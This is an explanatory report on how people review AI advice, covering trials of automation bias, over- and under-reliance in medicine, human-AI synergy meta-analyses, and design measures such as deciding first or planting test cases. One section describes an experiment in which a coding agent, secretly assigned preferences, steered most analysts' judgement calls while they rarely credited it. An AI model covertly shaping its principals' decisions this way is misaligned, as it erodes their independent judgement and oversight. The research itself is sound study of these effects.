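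The table overstates the harm from wrong advice, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories may differ only in how soon the patient should return. The readings had no consequences for patients, and the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which makes them far less accurate than the systems clinics use. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway experienced radiologists, but it can't show how often this happens in routine screening.

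### Physicians who had studied AI

Employers often respond to automation bias by teaching staff about it. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they chose. One group saw the model's suggestions unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. This second group reasoned less accurately.

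The course did not fully protect these physicians from following wrong advice. It may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group and untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial is therefore not evidence that training is useless, but employers have no basis for treating a certificate in AI literacy as proof that a reviewer will catch errors.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

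Suppliers of medical AI often add citations so that doctors can check an answer against its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested how doctors use these citations. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before answering and shows the passages it used. The trial version ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital can run on its own computers but that is much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

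Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their original choice. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

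Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's advice and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

The physicians had first answered alone, so Chanda and colleagues could limit their measure of reliance to cases where advice could make a difference. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician switched in 64.3% of them. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 64.6% of them. By this stricter measure, over-reliance and under-reliance were both about 35%. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since physicians who always deferred to CORA would have kept almost none of their right answers when it was wrong.

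The averages hide a large difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that did not.

| What the physician did | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right first answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

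The physicians gave up the right answer about two times in three when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, but they almost always resisted a wrong answer that had no such citation. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question. Such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation because it makes the answer look verifiable.

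The physicians in this trial had to review the evidence passage by passage, and some abandoned correct answers afterwards. This is a problem for rules that rely on such review, like the FDA's exemption for advisory software.

The result on wrong advice rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomize citation quality. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so being persuaded by the answer may have led them to read the passages more generously, rather than the other way around. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to pair right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and missing citations.

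### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Many expert decisions have no single correct answer. An analyst must choose what to measure and which method to use, and competent colleagues may choose differently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (27 October 2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomised trial of that assumption.

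The participants were 50 professionals who practise causal inference, the estimation of cause and effect from data. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Their task concerned a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises an advisory service for its members. The board would extend the service to all farms only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, and would otherwise discontinue it.

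To produce an estimate, each analyst had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a virtual coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. It could not invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. According to KIberblick, no participant suspected that the agent's views had been assigned.

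The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the figure for each choice:

| Choice | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count more | 90% |
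| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that did not | Compare the farms directly, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only farms that joined | All members | 81% |

A coin flip set the agent's preference, so analysts whom the agent did not influence would have matched it about half the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues measure the agent's influence as the share of analysts who chose an option when the agent favoured it, minus the share who chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points. If no analyst chose an option just to defy the agent, then in 72 of every 100 choices the analyst would have picked whichever option the agent favoured. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and half of those choices matched the agent's preference by chance, so 86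 of every 100 matched in total.

Many analysts may have had no opinion for the agent to overturn. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the choices, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But some analysts gave up preferences they had already expressed. In the 38 cases where the analyst had expressed a preference before the agent spoke, analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One of them had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent objected to two parts of the plan, 新智元 reports, the analyst gave in with a one-line reply.

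The agent also favoured a particular final recommendation, but its effect on the analysts' recommendations was smaller and uncertain. 新智元 reports that 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with a *p*-value of 0.069. If the agent had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. By this stage the analysts had less room for judgement, because their estimate either met the board's standard or didn't.

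The agent had already affected that estimate, though. Each of the four choices could move it by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4%. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted each analyst's recommendation from the coin flips for those four choices alone. Their predictions were right for 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

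After the task, the analysts explained their choices without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as the rest, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 73.

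These figures show that a written explanation is poor evidence of independent thought. A bank or drug company that keeps its reviewers' signed reasons on file may be keeping reasons that came from the AI. The figures do not prove that the analysts deceived themselves. The analysts were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and a person can sincerely adopt a good argument without recalling or citing its source.

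### Deference without a right answer

The 86% measures deference, meaning how far the agent's preference determined the analyst's choice. It is not an over-reliance rate, because neither option in the trial was wrong. It may even be sensible to take a colleague's suggestion when two options seem equally good.

This kind of deference can still matter to the board. Its members may believe they are paying for an experienced analyst's judgement, when a coin flip settled most of the choices behind the estimate. KIberblick notes that a review that looks only for mistakes would miss this, because the chosen method is legitimate.

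Outside the experiment, agents have preferences even though none are assigned by coin toss. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, KIberblick reports, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Fifty analysts using the same agent could therefore reach the same answer and appear to confirm one another. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese press report, reports the researchers' warning about this false consensus.

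The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the researchers instructed the agent to argue for one side, which an ordinary agent may do less consistently. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years or less of professional analysis experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. None of these limits is likely to explain an effect of 72 points, but specialists working in their own field might defer less.

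### The analysts who declined to use AI

Of the 61 analysts recruited, 11 chose to work without the AI agent. 新智元 reports that assessors reviewed all the analyses without knowing who had used the agent. They found serious errors of method or coding in 6 of the 11 analyses done without it (55%) and in 3 of the 50 done with it (6%). Analysts took a median of 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

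A gap in error rates that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, even with so few people. But the analysts chose for themselves whether to use the agent. Those who turned it down may have been less familiar with current tools, less practised at programming or less interested in finishing quickly. Any of these could affect the number of errors or the time taken, with or without AI. Assigning the analysts to the two groups at random would have tended to balance out such differences.

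The comparison still suggests why banning AI would be a crude response to the main result. The agent may well have prevented many coding errors, which can be checked against a right answer, while steering choices that have no right answer. An organisation that counted only errors would see the agent's benefit but not its influence on those choices.

### Why wrong advice sometimes does little harm

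Experts do not always follow wrong AI advice. In a 2026 lung pathology trial, harmful adoption of wrong AI answers was rare. Several differences between trials could explain why their results differ so much.

The most basic factor is how often the AI is wrong. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and half of one group's cases in the AI-literacy trial contained errors. CORA was wrong in about 12% of decisions. When an AI makes few errors, people have few chances to follow one, even if they would readily do so.

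The rate at which experts follow wrong advice also depends on which decisions researchers count. In the CORA trial, physicians gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. That is 2% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. A hospital needs the first figure to estimate how many patients an AI might harm, and the second to judge whether its doctors would catch the next error.

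A low error rate could make people more likely to follow a wrong answer when one appears. Participants who see a wrong answer in every third case may become suspicious, while a doctor who has seen 500 right answers in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. Experiments with many errors may therefore overstate how many wrong answers people follow in practice and understate how likely they are to follow a rare one.

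How easy an answer is to check may also matter. A pathologist who doubts an answer can look at the tissue again, but an analyst couldn't use the cooperative's files to establish which measure of productivity was right. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when the task is bounded and the person can easily check the output. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because Dratsch's radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and many still followed the wrong suggestion.

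Expertise offers some protection, but how much varied between trials. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, and finished less of the test as a result. In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家. This may be because expertise helps people recognise errors, and there were none for Anthropic's analysts to find.

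### Rejecting right advice

Under-reliance attracts less attention than over-reliance, but it accounted for more wrong answers in the CORA trial. Physicians kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had given the right one, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. The two errors occurred at almost the same rate, but CORA was right much more often than it was wrong, so physicians had many more chances to reject good advice.

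Poor citations also contributed to this. When CORA was right but none of its passages seemed to support the answer, physicians who had started out wrong stayed wrong in 33 of 50 decisions. Their caution was reasonable, and the same caution protected them when CORA was wrong and its citations were weak.

An earlier trial may show the same problem. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They may also have written poor prompts and never received the right suggestion. The trial did not measure which happened.

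Attempts to reduce over-reliance can therefore make answers less accurate if they only make people more suspicious. Suppose a warning had made the physicians in the CORA trial 10 percentage points less likely to change their answers, whether CORA was right or wrong. It would have stopped them from abandoning about 5 correct answers and from correcting about 17 wrong ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if wrong changes did far more harm than missed corrections, as when a doctor abandons a safe treatment for a dangerous one.

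## Whether a person and an AI decide better together

AI advice that corrects some of a doctor's answers may be worth having even if it makes others wrong. To judge whether it is, an organisation has to compare how well the doctor and the AI do together against a baseline, and the answer can depend on which baseline it chooses.

Suppose the quality reviewer at the vaccine plant judges 80 of every 100 shipments correctly when she works alone, and the AI alone judges 90 correctly. When she sees the AI's recommendation, she judges 85 correctly. Researchers call this improvement over the person alone augmentation. They speak of synergy only when a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. There is no synergy here, because the plant would make fewer mistakes if it followed the AI every time.

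Augmentation matters when a plant is considering whether to give its reviewers an AI, and synergy matters when it already has one and wants to know whether its decisions would get worse without the reviewers.

### Gains over people, losses against the better partner

The usual starting point is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled the results of 106 experiments. But Margondai, Rader and colleagues point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that most of those experiments predate current language models and that many used simple classifiers.

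The same three researchers have now built a version that updates itself, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, read the papers and extract the numbers. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 set. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | *g* in 2024 | *g* in October 2026 | Effect sizes in 2026 |
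|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | 1,955 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | 171 |

Hedges' *g* puts results from different tests on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a slight correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.53 means people with AI score 5.3 points higher on average than people without it. A *g* of −0.35 means they score 3.5 points lower on average than whichever does better alone, the person or the AI.

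The results behind these averages differ widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that, on both comparisons, over 90% of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Some pairings probably do achieve synergy, and a hospital or bank can't infer its own result from the average.

Augmentation depended most on which partner was stronger. People gained much more from an AI that outperformed them than from one they outperformed, and the AI's lead was widest in tasks that involve a decision. People also gained more when the AI explained its answer. Results on both comparisons were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. At the vaccine plant, the AI might calculate the loss of strength while the reviewer checks where the logger was and what happened on the route, instead of both judging the same summary.

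Vaccaro and colleagues treat these conditions as leads for further experiments. They tested each condition separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in many ways.

The synergy figure is also uncertain because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, and they may not be typical. Using the higher of the person's and the AI's solo scores as the standard also makes it slightly too hard to beat, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be the luckier one. Excluding the outlying experiments leaves a smaller loss (−0.20).

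*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a similar result in healthcare. In Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who could consult it. The physicians worked through up to six cases, and those with GPT-4 used it through an ordinary chat window. The confidence interval for the effect of GPT-4 access on physicians' scores ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better.

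*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused those six cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a decision partner. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case. The AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited the doctor to discuss it. Some of the 70 doctors saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and the rest saw it afterwards.

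*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. Clinicians could list up to three diagnoses and revise them after seeing the model's suggestion. The table also includes the dermatology trial of CORA, the assistant that cites its sources.

| Trial | Model | Participants | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
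|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | 70 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| CORA | Llama-4 Scout | 46 | 71% | 83% | about 88% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 97 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The rows report results from different tests, so scores can only be compared within a row. In each trial, doctors with AI scored between doctors alone and the AI alone. In Everett's trial, the gap between doctors with AI and the AI alone was small enough that it could be due to chance.

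Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier chat window to their design, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but their doctors also had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial.

The order of the opinions made no clear difference to the total score, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9 points more on the final diagnosis and next steps. One reason may be that the AI copied the doctors when it answered second, which gave them little chance to discover a mistake. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. The AI had instructions to ignore the doctor's answers, but they were already in the conversation.

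In the kidney trial, most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians not adopting correct suggestions. In 178 cases, GPT-5 showed a correct answer to a clinician whose first answer was wrong, and the clinician corrected it in only 85. Of 69 answers that were correct at first, one became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

Radiologists have shown the same reluctance with an image-reading AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes an experiment with 227 radiologists in which the AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure. Its help still did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight.

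Language models can help with treatment as well as diagnosis. In a 2025 study by Goh and colleagues, 92 physicians handled five written cases, with half of the physicians using GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*). *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that these physicians did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

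### Real records and real patients

Two larger projects used real patients' cases. Neither scored the AI alone, so they can provide evidence of augmentation but not of synergy.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google medical system that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 past patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two of them reviewed each patient's file, one with AMIE and one without. Heart specialists who did not know which assessment had used AMIE preferred the one made with it in 46.7% of cases and the one made without it in 32.7%, and called the rest a tie. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it.

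*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tracked patient outcomes in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The trial randomised 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool running on GPT-4o that reads the notes as the officer types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officers saw 9,691 patients during the trial.

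Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. The mix of clinics differed between the groups, and after adjusting for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial around an AI that would halve the failure rate, and their result makes an effect that large unlikely.

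An earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same clinics looked much more impressive. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the clinics' operator and OpenAI, examined nearly 40,000 visits. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors as the main results. The two studies are compatible, since expert reviewers in the trial also rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. But about 98% of patients in each group did well, which left little room for better decisions to improve their health.

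The Kenyan officers often did not follow good advice. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified.

### When review makes decisions worse

Suppose the AI at the vaccine plant is right 90% of the time. The reviewer overturns 10% of its right recommendations and repairs 40% of its wrong ones, meaning that she replaces them with the correct decision. With *p* again the share of recommendations that are right, *u* the under-reliance rate and *r* the share of wrong recommendations she repairs:

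accuracy together = *p* × (1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*) × *r*

That gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, so the plant makes the right decision 85% of the time with her review and 90% without it. Her review lowers accuracy even though she corrects 40% of the wrong recommendations and changes only 10% of the right ones to wrong, because there are nine times as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

| Per 1,000 shipments | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
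|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she overturns (10%) | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
| Wrong recommendations she repairs (40%) | 40 of 100 | 4 of 10 |
| Right decisions with review | 850 | 895 |
| Share of right recommendations she can overturn before review lowers accuracy | 4.4% | 0.4% |

Her review does not change accuracy overall when she wrongly overturns as many recommendations as she corrects, which happens when *u* = *r* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. With the better AI, if she wrongly overturns more than four of the 990 right recommendations, the plant would be more accurate without her.

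These rates are realistic. The published counts from the CORA trial imply that physicians gave a wrong final answer in about 10% of the decisions where CORA was right, and a right one in about 34% of those where it was wrong. To match CORA alone, they would have had to cut the first rate, 10%, to just under 5%.

Both *u* and *r* depend on how readily a reviewer overrides recommendations. If she overrides only when she is certain, she will reject fewer right recommendations but also accept more wrong ones. She can lower *u* and raise *r* together only by getting better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

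### When some mistakes cost more

The calculation so far counts every mistake equally. Suppose instead that a wrong release does 20 times as much harm as a needless retest.

If the AI is right 90% of the time and all 40 of the reviewer's repairs stop a wrong release, she prevents 800 units of harm per 1,000 shipments. If her 90 wrongful overrides all send sound vaccine for a retest, they cause 90 units of harm. Her review is then well worth having even though it lowers the plant's accuracy from 90% to 85%, because it prevents 710 more units of harm than it causes.

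The result depends on which mistakes she makes. Clinics short of vaccine might press her to release doses that the AI has rightly held back. If 38 or more of her 90 mistaken overrides are wrong releases, her review does more harm than it prevents.

A more accurate AI can also reverse the result. If the AI is right 99% of the time and she keeps the same habits, four repairs save 80 units while 99 needless retests cost 99. A repair would now have to prevent about 25 times as much harm as a wrongful override causes, up from a little over twice as much with the weaker AI. The plant could keep the benefit by letting her hold a shipment the AI would release, but not release one it would hold. Her time also has a cost, which can decide a close case.

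### What a reviewer can still add

A reviewer can improve on an accurate AI if she has information it lacks. In the cardiology trial, AMIE was given two measurements of how well a patient's heart pumped and concluded that one must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the scans. O'Sullivan and colleagues explain that AMIE had no access to the dates. At the vaccine plant, a reviewer might learn from a driver's phone call that someone unpacked the logger.

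An organisation can remove part of this advantage by giving the AI the missing records. An agent with access to the chart, for example, could have looked up the dates itself. The reviewer's advantage will last longest where it depends on information that nobody writes down.

She can also help if her mistakes differ from the AI's. Suppose she alone would be wrong about 200 shipments in 1,000 and the AI about 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, she would be right about 80 of the 100 shipments the AI gets wrong, and could correct those. If both rely on the same outdated stability data, she may be right about very few of the 100.

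Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often doctors and an AI make the same mistake, which few studies do. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant running on GPT-4o listened to every conversation but showed its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong and hidden, the doctor's leading diagnosis was the same wrong diagnosis about 39% of the time. When the wrong suggestion was shown, the figure was 56%, but the study was so small that the rise could be due to chance.

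Even when a person and an AI make different mistakes, someone has to work out which of them is right. One way to avoid this is to combine their opinions by formula. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a test that averaged the AI's probability and a senior clinician's confidence to get the final score. This was 98.1% accurate, compared with about 97% for either alone. The test had 100 cases, so the difference is about one case, which is only weak evidence that the combination is more accurate.

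Another reason to keep a reviewer is that she might catch rare but serious failures. Suppose a carrier switches to loggers that take a reading only every six hours, so short warm spells go unrecorded. The AI could recommend release for every shipment that week and still be right 99% of the time over the year. A reviewer who notices that the temperature curves have become unusually smooth might hold all of that week's shipments. Her record on ordinary shipments is weak evidence of how likely she is to do this, and the chance may be low after a long run of good recommendations.

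Trials can rarely settle whether review prevents such failures. Even in the Kenya trial, only six patients died, and later simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

### From written cases to real work

Most of the evidence on synergy in medicine comes from written cases, which probably make the AI look better than it is. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts. In a clinic, a doctor must get those facts by asking questions, examining the patient and ordering tests. Everett and colleagues add that language models learn from text that includes many cases in this format.

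A systematic review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, which Bentegeac and colleagues cite, supports this concern. The models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. But many of the studies tested models that are now obsolete, so the review is better evidence of the effect of realism than of what AI can do today.

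Written cases can also exaggerate how much AI helps doctors. The unaided clinicians in the kidney trial had no other source of help, and Cusacovich and colleagues told their doctors not to use outside references. In practice, doctors can look things up or ask a colleague, which leaves the AI less to add. But the volunteers in these trials had little time to get used to the tool, which could make the AI look less helpful than it would be with practice.

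All the models in these trials are weaker than the best models of late 2026. A better model should give doctors better advice, but it also raises the standard for synergy and reduces the number of right recommendations a reviewer can overturn before the two together do worse than the AI alone. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports a forecast, from an August essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, that AI alone will overtake physicians with AI in at least some parts of medicine. The trials on written cases are consistent with that forecast, but no trial has tested it on the treatment of real patients.

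Such a trial would be hard to run, because patients in the AI-only group would be left to an unreviewed system. The comparison is easier at a vaccine plant, which can record each AI recommendation before the reviewer sees it, retest a random sample of shipments whatever she decides, and compare the recommendation and her decision with the laboratory result. But the plant would need many retests. If the AI is right 99% of the time, 1,000 retests will find only about ten of its errors. If the reviewer corrects four of those, her true correction rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

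## Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent and in practice

A reviewer can catch an AI's errors only if she forms her own view and still has the skill to form a good one. Designers and researchers have proposed measures to protect reviewers' independence and skill. Most take time, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Recording an answer first

In a decide-first design, the vaccine reviewer sees the temperature curve and the stability data, and enters release, reject or retest before the AI's recommendation appears. She can then keep or change her answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this design to prevent anchoring, and add that it leaves a record for audits. The plant can use that record to count how often she corrected a mistake after seeing the advice and how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one.

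In a 2021 study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that participants over-relied on AI less when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

Wrong advice can still sway reviewers who decide first. The physicians in the CORA trial all answered alone first, but when CORA was wrong they gave up about a third of their right answers.

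The main drawback is that the reviewer has to work through every case in full, so the AI saves her little time. A plant could limit the extra work by requiring a first answer only for a random sample of shipments, or for those where a wrong release would do the most harm. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which the reviewer chooses whether and when to see the AI's output, but the reviewers who trust the AI most will probably look at it immediately.

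### Showing the case for each option

An AI can also set out the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. The vaccine reviewer might see that the estimated loss of strength is within limits, which favours release, and that nobody counted a stop at an airport, which favours a retest. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe this approach, known as evaluative AI, in *Show me the evidence*. It is meant to make the reviewer compare the options rather than accept or reject a proposal. However, it gives her more to read, and the AI's case for a poor option may make that option look better than it is.

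A list of alternatives may not help if the AI ranks them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 short cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's first answer right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
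|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short reason for each | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the ranked list repeated the AI's wrong first answer most often, even though the list resembles the way doctors are taught to consider alternatives.

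The comparison is slightly biased against the list format, because GPT-4 got seven of the 20 cases wrong when it produced a list but only four or five in the other formats. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but the advantage was no longer significant when they compared only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better answers rather than better explanations. The experiment also did not test evaluative AI, which does not recommend one option over the others.

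### Showing the evidence

Warren and colleagues studied how people use evidence when it is easy to access. They asked 208 non-experts to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each participant saw the verdict and the AI's stated certainty, and could open the two documents behind it. Some also saw a written explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

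Participants rated the documents the most useful source of information, whether or not the AI's answer was right, expressed certainty or came with an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation to read. These ratings do not prove that the documents improved anyone's decisions. In the pilot, people with unlimited time often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit and stopped asking people to judge the claim itself.

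The evidence has to be visible without opening a link. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants opened at least one source link only 22–28% of the time. The vaccine reviewer's screen should therefore open with the temperature curve rather than a link to the logger file.

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chatbot that answered questions about factory data. The chatbot users found the work less demanding and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither group was consistently more accurate. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two tools, so that people can ask questions while the data stay on the screen.

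### When an explanation helps

Explanations can make reviewers more likely to accept wrong advice, because a fluent explanation gives them a reason to stop looking. Many organisations expect explanations to have the opposite effect. Mitchell and colleagues point out that explanations can themselves be wrong and can anchor the reviewer's judgement. Figliè and colleagues cite research that links over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations.

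Whether an explanation helps depends largely on how easily the reader can check it. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much participants could earn by being right. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

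When the AI is right 95 times in 100, the vaccine reviewer spends almost seven hours on full checks, at 20 minutes each, for every error she finds. If the explanation identified the stability study, the formulation and the line of the table that the AI used, she might confirm the figure in one minute and find an error for every 20 minutes of checking. An explanation that the vaccine "tolerates brief warm spells" would make the recommendation sound better without giving her anything to check.

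A quick check catches errors only in what it covers. The reviewer would notice that the AI had used data for an older formulation, but not that it had missed the stop at the airport.

The AI can also state its confidence, which takes almost no time to read. Warren and colleagues cite experiments in which numbers or phrases such as "I'm not sure" helped people recognise unreliable advice and reduced over-reliance. This works only if the AI is wrong more often when it reports low confidence. If it reports 98% confidence in an estimate based on the wrong formulation, the figure will discourage the reviewer from checking.

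### Planted cases and limits on workload

An organisation can plant errors to find out whether a reviewer still catches them. For example, she sees what looks like an ordinary shipment with a recommendation to release it, but the temperature curve comes from an old shipment that failed its laboratory test. After she decides, the system tells her that the case was planted. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags.

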